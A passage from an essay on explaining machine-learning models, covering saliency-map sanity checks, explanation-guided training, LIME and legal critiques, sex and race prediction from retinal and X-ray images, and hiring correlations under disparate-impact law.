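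Snow was also easy to find, and 12 of the 27 students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. In a harder test, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) trained models to rely on misleading cues planted in the images, then examined whether explanations would expose a cue to someone who did not know what to look for. The three types of explanation tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. This is understandable, because highlighting a region shows where a model responds but not whether it responds to the objects there or to their sharpness. Methods that highlight parts of the input also sometimes pointed to a planted cue that the model was not using.

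*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more positive conclusion. It proposes a way to score how well explanation methods detect unknown cues, and argues that some may be effective. Research of this kind compares explanations of models that rely on a cue with explanations of models that don't. A reviewer usually has only one model, and may miss a difference that is clear when researchers compare two.

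### Convincing pictures from scrambled models

The explanations of the husky classifier discussed so far have been right about the snow. Many other methods explain an image classifier with a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are supposed to be the ones that mattered most. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some of these maps look convincing even after the model's learned weights are replaced with random values.

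Their first test replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, with random ones. They started at the layer nearest the output and worked back through the network, making a new map at each stage. If a map depends on what the model learned, it should change a lot. They ran the test on several networks, including a version of Inception trained to recognise objects in photographs.

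Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced maps that hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Two other methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer. Some methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, people could still make out the shape of a bird after the researchers had scrambled several layers. However, the map's values had changed and no longer matched the original ones on which pixels counted for or against the answer.

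For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network on it. The network memorised the wrong labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned its shape.

The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no trained model, yet its output looks very similar to some saliency maps. Most people expect a bird classifier to respond to the bird's outline, so they easily mistake an image of that outline for an explanation. Judging these maps by eye therefore favours methods that redraw the object in the photograph.

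*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight-scrambling test depend on the images and the task, so the test may prove less than it seemed to. The paper used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pictures because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained models and gave a visibly different map for a random one. Guided Backpropagation may therefore be more useful than it first appeared, but a reviewer with an ordinary photograph of one bird still can't tell from the map whether the model has learned anything.

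Passing the test also shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. A map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps before and after scrambling, but goes too far in taking this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The 2018 tests did not include LIME, so their results are not evidence for or against it.

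### Training a model to have plausible explanations

If an explanation shows that a model relies on the background, a developer may try to correct the model by correcting the explanation. In explanation-guided learning, people mark the part of each image that should matter, and the training program uses those marks as well as the right answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether this changes what the model relies on or only how its explanations look.

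In one experiment, researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and trained models to name the item. They also added one of three shortcuts that hinted at the answer: a coloured square in the corner, a tint over the whole image, or a type of background that usually went with a type of clothing, much like the snow behind the wolves. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the right answer in 95% of the training images.

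Because they had built the images themselves, Dembinsky and colleagues could measure several things separately:

- **Robustness:** how accurate the model is when the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.
- **Reliance:** how well it does when it sees only the clothing, compared with only the shortcut.
- **Plausibility:** how much of the explanation's highlighting falls on the clothing.
- **Fidelity:** how well the explanation identifies the pixels that affect the model's answer. The researchers erased pixels in order of their supposed importance, and then in the reverse order, to see when the answer changed.

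One group of training methods penalised explanations that highlighted anything outside the clothing. This raised the share of highlighting on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Another group changed the training images instead. The best of these methods, which also trained the model on copies showing only the clothing, raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points but made the explanations only modestly more plausible. A developer comparing explanations would probably pick the first approach, even though it did less to fix the model.

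Neither approach reliably improved fidelity. In one case, the researchers applied all their training methods together to a network that had relied on the coloured square. The network became more accurate without the square and relied more on the clothing, and its explanations also highlighted the clothing more. But fidelity fell, apparently because the explanations had changed more than the model had. Before the correction, an explanation that highlighted the square could look absurd and still be accurate. Freiesleben and König worry that their field could become an "ML trustwashing machine", and training a model to produce better-looking explanations is an obvious way for that to happen.

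Training on cut-out clothing also helped more when the clothing could be separated from the shortcut. It worked well for the square and for strongly misleading backgrounds, but less well for the tint, which covered the clothing too. These were artificial images with known shortcuts, so the gains may differ for medical scans or real photographs.

### Whether a simplified explanation is good enough

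The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) object to the whole practice of explaining a complex model with a simpler one in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, using LIME as their main example. In their view, people ask for the reasons behind a decision and receive a story worked out afterwards to fit it.

They illustrate this with an imaginary law school that admits students based on their college grades and their score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On invented data for 150 students, a neural network makes six mistakes and a simple linear formula makes nine. The school uses the network and explains it with a straight line that approximates the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection. The line is accurate near the middle, but for an applicant with an LSAT score of 175, it puts the required grade average at about 3.0, while the network's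 cutoff is 3.4. An applicant who relied on the explanation could reapply and be rejected again.

Babic and Cohen acknowledge that LIME would fit a new line for that applicant, but they think this makes matters worse. Two rejected applicants could receive different rules, and each would have been admitted under the other's rule. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design". This seems too harsh if the school makes clear that each rule applies only to similar applicants, since a curve has different slopes in different places. The complaint is fair if the school presents one of those lines as its admission rule.

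They also compare LIME to a court clerk who has to explain why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the lack of one as the reason. If they had all worn blue T-shirts instead, that pattern would have fitted just as well, but the clerk would not have mentioned it. By choosing a plausible reason, the clerk avoids a silly explanation but still gives a false one that people will believe.

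This comparison explains well how plausibility misleads, but it is slightly unfair to LIME. The clerk only looks at past decisions, while LIME changes the input and runs the model again, which is more like asking the judge to decide the same case with a different T-shirt. If greying out the snow makes the wolf score drop sharply, the model's score for that photograph depends on that patch. The test can still mislead, because a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the model's training data.

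Babic and Cohen consider the reply that a decision needs only a good justification. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits a refusal, such as low income, even if its model acted on something else. Babic and Cohen answer with the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. The second pilot needs to know the real reason the first one slows down, because a merely acceptable reason won't help predict when it will happen again. Babic and Cohen also point out that a judge could use acceptable reasons to hide racial bias. They accept that human judges may not know their own motives, but think we can ask more of a model, because developers can choose one whose workings people can follow. They would not require such models everywhere, since some are less accurate, but suggest a ban on opaque models may be right where democratic freedoms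 or fair procedure are at stake.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) takes a harder line, arguing that the problems are fundamental and that better implementation will not remove them.

Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* defends simplified explanations. People justify most human decisions by giving a few beliefs and aims. A council that bans tall buildings explains that it wants to protect local parks, and nobody expects an account of what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks a short explanation that omits most of a model's workings is often good enough for judging a decision, if it lets people predict the model's behaviour at least as accurately as human reasons let them predict human behaviour. Zerilli uses the husky case as an example. "Snow means wolf" is a very incomplete description of a neural network's calculations, but a reviewer needs no more detail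 to reject the rule.

The two sides agree more than they seem to, because both care about prediction. The law school's single line fails Zerilli's test for applicants with very high LSAT scores, since it predicts admission for people whom the network rejects. The snow explanation probably passes, because it matches what the researchers saw in their 60 extra photographs. But the students' loss of trust could not show whether they understood the rule, and the researchers didn't test this by asking them to predict the classifier's answers on new pictures.

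Zerilli also accepts that some explanations will mislead. If many features matter equally, a short list leaves out too much to predict the model's output, and a complete list is too long to help. In a harder case, a model uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race, and the explanation gives race as the reason for a high risk score. Zerilli considers this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores, because it draws attention to the correlation. Babic and Cohen would presumably consider it another false reason. Its usefulness seems to depend on the reader's purpose. It could alert an auditor to possible discrimination, but it would mislead a developer looking for the feature to remove.

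Zerilli concedes that even a short explanation that predicts the model well may not help a reviewer judge a nonintuitive rule.

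## Sex from retinal photographs and race from X-rays

The snow rule was easy to reject because everybody knows that snow is not part of a wolf. In medical imaging, researchers have found patterns that even specialists could not see, so the specialists had no knowledge to check them against. A Google team found one while trying to estimate the risk of heart disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on photographs of 284,335 patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease.

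The researchers tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. The networks estimated age to within about three and a half years on average. They could also tell men from women, which ophthalmologists had never learned to do from retinal photographs, with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups.

Poplin and colleagues then made heat maps showing which parts of each photograph mattered most to each prediction. Three ophthalmologists noted what each map highlighted, without knowing which prediction it was for. The maps for systolic blood pressure highlighted blood vessels in 98 cases out of 100. The maps for sex highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78 cases and blood vessels in 71.

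Poplin and colleagues were encouraged that the maps for blood pressure, age and smoking highlighted blood vessels, and took this as one sign that the predictions would hold up elsewhere. This is a test of plausibility, since doctors expect high blood pressure to affect vessels. Doctors had no such expectation about sex, so they could not judge whether a highlighted optic disc was plausible. The maps also did not show whether men's and women's discs differed in size, shape or colour. They came from smaller, less accurate networks trained separately, so they did not show which parts of the image were used by the network that reached 97%.

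### Fourteen guesses about male and female eyes

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to turn such pictures into testable claims. They trained their own network to predict sex from about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes, and it reached an AUC of 66% on one test set and 73% on another. They made heat maps and used a program that altered photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper.

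The team used these pictures to make 14 specific guesses, including that men have larger optic discs and that their blood vessels have more branches. They measured each feature in 100 new photographs, then tested the nine guesses that passed in another 400. Five passed again. The table lists those five and one that failed, with the size of each difference in standard deviations.

| Men compared with women | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
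|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More of the upper quarter nearest the temple covered by vessels | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Larger optic disc (failed) | 0.71 | 0.12 |

All the differences shrank, as usually happens when researchers pick the most striking results from a small sample. The heat maps had highlighted the optic disc, and the first test strongly supported a difference in its size, so a team that stopped there would have had a convincing but probably false explanation.

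The heat maps came from a version of Guided GradCAM, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' weight-scrambling test. That would be a serious problem if Delavari and colleagues had offered the maps as evidence, but they used them only as a source of ideas, which can be true even if the maps are unreliable. The second set of photographs supports the claim that men's retinas have more vessel branches, though it doesn't prove that the network uses this difference.

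The team also tried to teach people the new features. Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs were shown pairs of eyes, one male and one female, and asked to pick the male one. Before training, the ophthalmologists got 51.6% right and the others 52.0%, about what guessing would give. After a lesson and some practice, lasting about 15 minutes in total, they got 65.9% and 66.2%. The practice included 50 pairs with the right answers marked, and no group practised without the lesson, so people may have learned partly from the answers rather than from the five features.

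Choosing the male eye from a random pair is the task that the AUC measures, so the scores are roughly comparable. People scored 66%, close to the score of the small network that had inspired the lesson, but Poplin and colleagues' network scored 97%.

### What nobody has explained about the retina

Most of that gap remained in 2026. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive. Its formula uses 42 measurements that ophthalmologists can name, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina at nine places. The formula correctly identified the sex of 80.4% of people over 40. That accuracy can't be compared directly with an AUC, but Yamashita and colleagues conclude that their measurements may miss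 part of the difference between the sexes.

Different networks may rely on different features. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes one network whose explanations pointed to the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, and another whose explanations pointed to the optic disc. The first network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from outside its original dataset. Poplin and colleagues' test patients came from the same two programmes as their training patients, so their network may also score below 97% on photographs from elsewhere.

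People have meanwhile found it easy to come up with explanations for retinal findings. Yamashita and colleagues used their formula to score how feminine each eye looked. Female hormones seem to protect against high blood pressure, so if a feminine retina reflects those hormones, women with high blood pressure should have less feminine eyes, but their eyes were more feminine. The researchers then divided the women at 50, the average age of menopause in Japan, and found the difference only in the older group. They suggested that high hormone levels had protected these women until menopause. They rightly call this explanation hypothetical, since only sex was related to the score in an analysis that also considered age, smoking and illness.

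In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues applied their method to eyes damaged by diabetes. The heat maps highlighted the central retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. They therefore suggested that women may be at higher risk of swelling in the central retina, and men at higher risk of the advanced stage of the disease, in which new vessels grow. They say this needs further research. Like the 14 guesses before anyone had measured a new photograph, it is still untested.

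### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from a medical image, and that race was irrelevant to reading one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a genetic one. Their three main collections of chest X-rays covered about 209,000 patients. When they trained a network on one collection and tested it on another, the AUC was between 91% and 98%. Networks also predicted race from chest scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

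The researchers tested some of their proposed explanations by checking how well the suspected factor predicted race without the image. They tested the others by removing the factor from the image and checking whether the network could still predict race.

| Suspected source of the signal | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 55% |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 61% at most |
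| Breast density | Predict race from density and age alone | 61%, against 81% from mammograms |
| Several factors at once | Predict race from age, sex, disease and build | 64–65% |
| Bone density | Hide the brightest parts of the X-ray | 94–96% |

None of these explanations accounted for the networks' success. Networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the X-ray as with the whole, so the signal was not confined to one part of the picture. They could still predict race after the researchers filtered out all but the finest detail, which left a picture that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as an X-ray.

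However, a network the team trained on data with equal rates of disease across groups reached only 75%. Disease may therefore have helped more than the other tests imply, unless the balanced dataset was too small. Gichoya and colleagues also accept that many weak signals could add up, and that some bone may have remained visible after they hid the brightest areas.

### How hospitals take the pictures

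Gichoya and colleagues considered whether staff might image patients of different races differently. They thought this unlikely, because networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of machine still predicted race, and because two of their datasets came from places that "presumably" handled all patients alike.

Later work challenged that presumption. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the way staff take an X-ray affects how networks recognise race, and that correcting for this reduces underdiagnosis, in which a model classes sick patients as healthy. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes view position, such as whether the beam enters through the chest or the back, as a major contributor. Staff often X-ray very sick patients in bed, from the front, so view position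 could differ between groups that reach hospital by different routes.

Two other papers support this. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of age and sex from heart ultrasound videos carried over from one institution to another, but predictions of race did not and seemed to depend on other known differences between the groups. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses a program to describe in words how two sets of X-rays differ, attributes race prediction largely to causes outside the body. That conclusion is broad for a comparison of White and Asian patients. The evidence on X-rays shows that image settings supply part of the signal, but nobody has shown that they supply all of it.

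A strange rule can therefore be reliable but unexplained, explained after testing, or an artefact. The retinal rule was reliable but unexplained when Poplin and colleagues found it, and most of it is still unexplained. Researchers have explained the difference in vessel branches after testing, at least in the sense that they can name it, measure it in new eyes and teach it, though they don't know why men have more branches. The effect of view position on race prediction is an artefact because it comes from how staff take the X-ray, not from the patient's body.

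One network can rely on patterns in all three states at once. An artefact can also be very reliable, like the sneaker colours that correlated with shoe size. High accuracy in several hospitals doesn't rule out an artefact if all of them have the same habits.

### Whether diagnostic models use race

A network that can be trained to predict race may not use race when its task is to find pneumonia. Gichoya and colleagues do not clearly separate having this ability from using it. They say models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different health outcomes, but also that their study did not establish any new disparities.

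The disparities they had in mind came from earlier work. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* explains that underdiagnosis is serious because a patient whom a model wrongly calls healthy may get no treatment. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) examines whether models use race, sex and age as shortcuts when they diagnose disease. MIT News (2024) reports that the models that predicted these traits best also had the largest gaps in diagnostic performance between groups. This is consistent with shortcut use, but something else about the models or their data could have caused both.

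Other evidence suggests the shortcut is weak. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* cites research in which the internal data of diagnostic models revealed race about as much as those of a network trained on everyday photographs, which had no reason to learn a patient's race. The same line of research found that underdiagnosis of Black patients tended to disappear after adjustment for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

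Gaps in diagnosis can also have a simpler explanation. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. None had a significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital. But at a shared threshold (the score above which a model reports disease), 107 models had significant racial differences in false-alarm rates at one hospital, and 54 did at the other. The typical gap was 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

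These findings are compatible because the AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Suppose healthy patients in one group score 10, 20, 30 and 40, and sick ones score 50 and 60. In another group, every score is 10 points higher. The model ranks the patients in each group perfectly, but a threshold of 45 flags no healthy patients in the first group and one in four in the second. The paper advises developers who find a racial gap to examine the threshold first. That could reduce the harm, but it would not explain why one group's scores are higher.

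*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) measures how easily traits such as race can be read from a model's internal data, separately measures the gap in underdiagnosis, and compares both results before and after erasing information from those data. If the gap stays the same after race has been successfully erased, the model's ability to recognise race probably doesn't cause the gap.

### When a reliable signal is a bad reason

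Suppose that a faint shadow on the lung means pneumonia in 20% of patients, whatever their race, but that doctors at one hospital miss half the cases among Black patients. The hospital's records will show pneumonia in 20% of White patients with the shadow and 10% of Black patients. A model that can distinguish the two groups will learn to estimate half the risk for Black patients. The model will look accurate if the hospital tests it against its own records, because those records omit the same cases. As with the asthma rule, the learned pattern correctly describes what happened in the hospital but is a poor guide to who needs care.

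An AUC of 97% for predicting race doesn't show whether this has happened. It shows that the image contains information about race, but a doctor needs to know whether that information improves the diagnosis of a particular disease, and for which patients.

Whether a model's use of sex or race is justified can depend on the task. Doctors already enter a patient's sex in standard heart-risk calculators, so a retinal model that infers sex to predict heart risk uses a factor they accept. Inferring it adds little, though, because the patient's sex is already on file. Using race to score one patient lower than another with the same lung shadow on an X-ray would need a much stronger defence.

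Removing race from the images may not be possible. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the signal that reveals it by cropping, blurring or filtering, and they recommend checking how well models perform for each group instead. A hospital can do this without understanding the signal, but it needs to compare the model's output with diagnoses that don't repeat the errors in its old records.

### Robbins's dilemma

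A correct decision can also rest on an unacceptable reason. The philosopher Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines an algorithm that flags someone as a dangerous criminal because of their race. Even if the person is dangerous, their race does not justify the decision.

Robbins thinks that an explanation helps people check a machine learning model's decision only if they know which considerations are acceptable. For a loan, they might accept the applicant's ratio of debt to savings and reject the applicant's height. But if they already know this, Robbins argues, they could write the acceptable considerations into an ordinary program that everyone can read, and would not need a learned rule. Robbins would therefore keep machine learning away from decisions that require an explanation and use it for tasks such as picking out moles for a biopsy, where accuracy is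 what matters.

The argument has a gap, because people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing what rule to write. Doctors would have accepted age and temperature as reasons for a pneumonia score, but they still needed data to find out how many points each should add.

The best reply is that people can recognise or test a good reason that they would not have thought of. Robbins considers a version of this reply in which a diagnostic model relies on a very specific eye colour. Doctors could not say at once whether this was acceptable, but they could test whether the colour indicated the disease. If it did, Robbins says, doctors would have learned something from the model and could then write eye colour into an ordinary program.

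On this view, reviewers don't need a complete list of good reasons in advance. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* argues that established beliefs can limit which signs of disease experts think of testing. The retinal study supports this, since ophthalmologists started at chance and improved within minutes once told what to look for. Delavari and colleagues compare it with an older experiment on telling the sex of day-old chicks, in which novices matched professionals after learning a single feature. In both cases, finding the feature seems to have been harder than using it.

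Writing the new reason into an ordinary program works well only if the reasons people have found account for most of the model's success, and for the retina they don't yet. Replacing the best network with Yamashita and colleagues' 42 measurements would probably cause many more mistakes. Those mistakes hardly matter for sex, which nobody needs a photograph to establish, but for a serious disease they could mean missed cases. Robbins is still right about the part of the model's rule that nobody has explained, because no reviewer can approve it by reading it. A hospital that wants to use it has to rely on tests of how patients fare.

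The eye-colour test would also need more care than Robbins suggests. Eye colour varies with ancestry, so a colour might be correlated with a diagnosis only because doctors examine some ancestry groups more often than others. Before writing the test into a program, doctors would have to check that the correlation holds within each group, among patients they examined equally thoroughly.

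## Web browsers and musical taste in hiring

Evolv was an American company that analysed data on hourly workers for large employers. Around 2013 it reported that people who applied online with a browser they had installed themselves, such as Firefox or Chrome, stayed in the job longer than people who used the browser that came with their computer. A hiring rule based on this finding is as easy to read as the furniture shop's rule about lower-case typing, and it seems to have as little to do with the outcome it predicts. Rejected applicants in the United States can challenge a hiring rule in court, so legal scholars have argued about whether an employer may use a rule like this one when nobody can explain it.

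*What Your Web Browser Says About You*, an excerpt from Adam Grant's popular book on nonconformists, describes how the economist Michael Housman studied why some call-centre workers stay longer than others. Housman expected job-hoppers to quit early, but people who had held five jobs in five years were no more likely to leave than people who had held one. On a whim, he then checked whether workers' browsers made a difference. Firefox and Chrome users stayed 15% longer and were 19% less likely to miss work. After 90 days on the job, their customers were as satisfied as other workers' customers were after 120.

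Nobody seems to have published the methods behind these figures. City AM's *Are algorithms the future of hiring* credits the 15% to Evolv and to data on more than 30,000 employees. Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015) gives the same percentage but credits it to Cornerstone OnDemand, which had bought Evolv, and to data on about 50,000 people. All of them had taken an online assessment and then got jobs in customer service or sales, so the figures leave out rejected applicants. The reports don't give the average stay or a margin of error, and they don't make clear whether Housman compared people of the same age, in the same town or at the same employer.

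Chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the standard deviation of lengths of stay is about equal to the average, which is common in jobs that people leave at a steady rate, the margin of error with 30,000 workers would be roughly 2.4% of the average stay. A 15% gap is far larger than chance would be likely to produce, even if Housman had tried a hundred other features first. But the workers came from many employers, and a few large call centres with young staff and low turnover might produce much of the gap.

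Where people applied could matter too. MIT Technology Review's *The Machine Readable Workforce* (2013) describes how applicants to Xerox took Evolv's 30-minute test at home, and how Xerox stopped reading the résumés of those who scored in the "red" band. Someone who takes such a test on a library computer usually can't install a browser, so the browser used may partly indicate whether the applicant owns a computer.

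### A story about character

Commentators almost immediately explained the pattern by the users' character. Xray Delta's *You're Hired*, a repost of a 2013 article from The Economist, says the pattern could be a coincidence, but that some analysts think people who install a browser take the time to reach informed decisions. Smithsonian magazine's *How Big Data Will Mean the End to Job Interviews* suggests that such people are more proactive and resourceful, and in the next sentence praises Evolv for not speculating. In a 2015 radio interview quoted in The Billfold's *The Subtle Economics of Facebook, Google, Firefox, and Chrome* (2015), Housman said "We don't know where the causality is", then called Firefox users informed consumers who care about their productivity.

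Grant omits the hedges, writing that workers who kept the default browser also followed the script on sales calls, while the others looked for new ways to sell and fixed whatever they disliked about their jobs. The excerpt gives no measurements of these behaviors. Scientific American's *Originals*, a review of the book, then presents the explanation as Housman's conclusion.

At Grant's request, Housman checked whether Firefox and Chrome users were simply better with computers by comparing workers' scores on tests of typing and computer knowledge. The two groups scored about the same, and the gap between browser groups remained after Housman adjusted for the scores. This makes computer skill an unlikely cause, but it isn't evidence for initiative over the many other possible causes that nobody checked.

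Evolv's results could also support the opposite story. Smithsonian magazine reports that Evolv found creative call-centre workers tend to stay and inquisitive ones don't. In Michigan Public's *How Do You Spot A Nonconformist* (2016), Grant describes the typical Firefox user as somebody who wonders whether there is a better browser. That person sounds inquisitive, so if Firefox users had quit sooner, the same description would have explained it just as well.

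People may also have liked the story because they already looked down on Internet Explorer. In Scientific American's *Study Claiming That Internet Explorer Users Had Low IQs Was a Hoax*, the writer admits believing the invented result without question because it suited a prejudice against the browser.

Housman said that Cornerstone's clients did not consider applicants' browsers when hiring, because applicants would find it too intrusive. The browser rule matters mainly as a test case for the many lesser-known correlations in hiring models.

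### What Kim would ask of an employer

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers deliberate discrimination and *disparate impact*, which occurs when a rule that doesn't mention any group still excludes one group much more than another. Courts handle disparate impact in three steps. First, the applicant must show the unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to another method that would serve the employer's purpose with less harm.

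Pauline Kim, the legal scholar who wanted people to be able to debate a model's grounds, argues that if a correlation is enough to show business necessity, any competently built model will pass the second step, because developers build these models by searching for facts that correlate with job performance. If a model has an unequal effect, she would therefore require the employer to prove that errors or gaps in the data have not distorted it and that the relationships it uses are "substantively meaningful". An employer would lose if it couldn't say what its model relies on.

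Deciding which relationships are meaningful is difficult. Kim thinks an unobserved trait probably explains the browser finding, though it could be a coincidence. Kim is more suspicious of a study that linked liking curly fries on Facebook to higher intelligence. Both are correlations from large datasets, and the main difference seems to be how easily an explanation comes to mind. Selbst and Barocas read Kim as making this the test, so that a correlation with an unequal effect would be illegal if nobody could tell a convincing story about it.

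### The police department and the favourite song

Grimmelmann and Westreich's *Incomprehensible Discrimination* proposes a similar duty in an invented court opinion about the police department of Zootopia, a city of talking animals from a Disney film. The department trained a model on its personnel files to predict how well applicants will perform after five years. It first deleted each officer's species but kept thousands of other facts, including their favourite song by a pop star called Gazelle. For applicants who otherwise resemble one particular officer, choosing "Try Everything" adds 1.8 points to the predicted performance. The department used to hire carnivores and herbivores in proportion to their numbers, but since it began using the model it has hired almost only carnivores.

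Four officers stand for the whole dataset:

| Officer | Diet | Model's score | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 100 | 50 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 100 | 150 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 150 | 200 |

The scores predict performance, since officers who scored 100 have an average performance of 100 and those who scored 150 average 150. But every carnivore gets one score and every herbivore the other, so the scores may only reflect what an applicant eats. With its threshold of 120, the department would hire Bert and reject Charles, even though Charles is the better officer.

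The fictional court rules that when a model has an unequal effect, the employer must show that the model's scores explain job performance and don't just correlate with it. One way to do this is to identify a hidden variable that is not discriminatory. For example, the department could produce evidence that up-tempo songs motivate officers to exercise, which helps them chase criminals. If instead officers who are already motivated like fast music, the department could measure motivation directly and ignore the songs.

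The opinion is unclear about how strict this duty is. It rejects an incomprehensible model as a business necessity, but also describes the causal account as preferable and not "absolutely required". It is clearer that the department should do the work and bear the consequences of not understanding the model, because it chose the model and holds the data. The duty applies only when an algorithm produced the rule and the rule has an unequal effect.

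### An unknown but legitimate cause

Selbst and Barocas object that failing to explain a model's rule doesn't show that the model has learned group membership. An unmeasured trait (a *latent variable*) may affect both musical taste and job performance and have nothing to do with race or species. If nobody can think of that trait, Grimmelmann and Westreich's court would treat a legitimate rule as discriminatory.

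This is a reasonable objection to relying on stories, but it is slightly unfair to Grimmelmann and Westreich, who themselves discuss hidden variables and ask for evidence of them. The two sides mainly disagree about who should lose when there isn't enough evidence to decide.

Two hypothetical call centres, one in Ohio and one in Utah, each have 1,000 workers. At both, the 400 workers who installed their own browser stay 11.5 months on average, 15% longer than the 10-month average for the other 600. At each centre, 250 of the 400 workers in group A installed a browser, compared with 150 of the 600 in group B. If applicants resemble the workers, hiring only people who installed their own browser would accept 62.5% of applicants from group A and 25% from group B.

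In Ohio, how long people stay depends on a skill, such as keeping calm with angry callers. People with it stay 13 months and those without it stay 9. In both group A and group B, five in eight of those who installed a browser have the skill, compared with one in four of the others. In Utah, neither the browser nor the skill affects how long people stay. Group A stays 13 months and group B stays 9, perhaps because supervisors give group B the worst shifts.

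| Average stay in months | Installed a browser | Kept the default |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, group A | 11.5 | 10 |
| Ohio, group B | 11.5 | 10 |
| Utah, group A | 13 | 13 |
| Utah, group B | 9 | 9 |
| Everyone, at either centre | 11.5 | 10 |

An employer that records only browsers and lengths of stay sees the bottom row and can't tell the centres apart. Recording group membership shows the difference, because within each group the browser predicts length of stay in Ohio but not in Utah. The Zootopian model fails the same test, since it gives all herbivores the same score. For this reason, Kim argues that employers should keep data on race and sex. An employer that deletes this data, as the police department deleted its data on species, can't make the comparison.

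The comparison also answers much of Selbst and Barocas's objection. The Ohio employer could show that its rule is not merely a stand-in for group membership before anyone had identified the skill. Identifying the skill would still be worthwhile. If the employer tested applicants for calmness instead of using their browsers, it would admit about 48% of group A and 34% of group B, a much smaller difference, and the people it hired would stay 13 months on average.

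Real workforces will usually show a mix of the two patterns, and averages from small groups are unreliable. A rule can also predict well within every racial group and still be unfair. For example, if browser choice reflected whether applicants owned a computer, a rule based on it might predict length of stay within each group while excluding poorer applicants from all of them.

### Keeping strange rules or rejecting them

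The default in the technical literature is to keep a strange rule unless it looks plainly wrong. Selbst and Barocas point out that Kim, like Grimmelmann and Westreich, reverses this default and would reject the rule unless somebody can explain it, at least when it has an unequal effect.

An employer that keeps strange rules by default will keep the Utah rule, and the mistake will harm group B. If a court rejects such rules by default, the Ohio employer loses a useful one, and some applicants may lose out too. Smithsonian magazine reports that Evolv found people with criminal records made better call-centre workers than others, and that the long-term unemployed did as well as anyone. Xerox widened the range of people it would consider because of such data. An employer that first demanded a sensible explanation for these findings might have kept the old prejudice, because there was a sensible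 explanation for that too.

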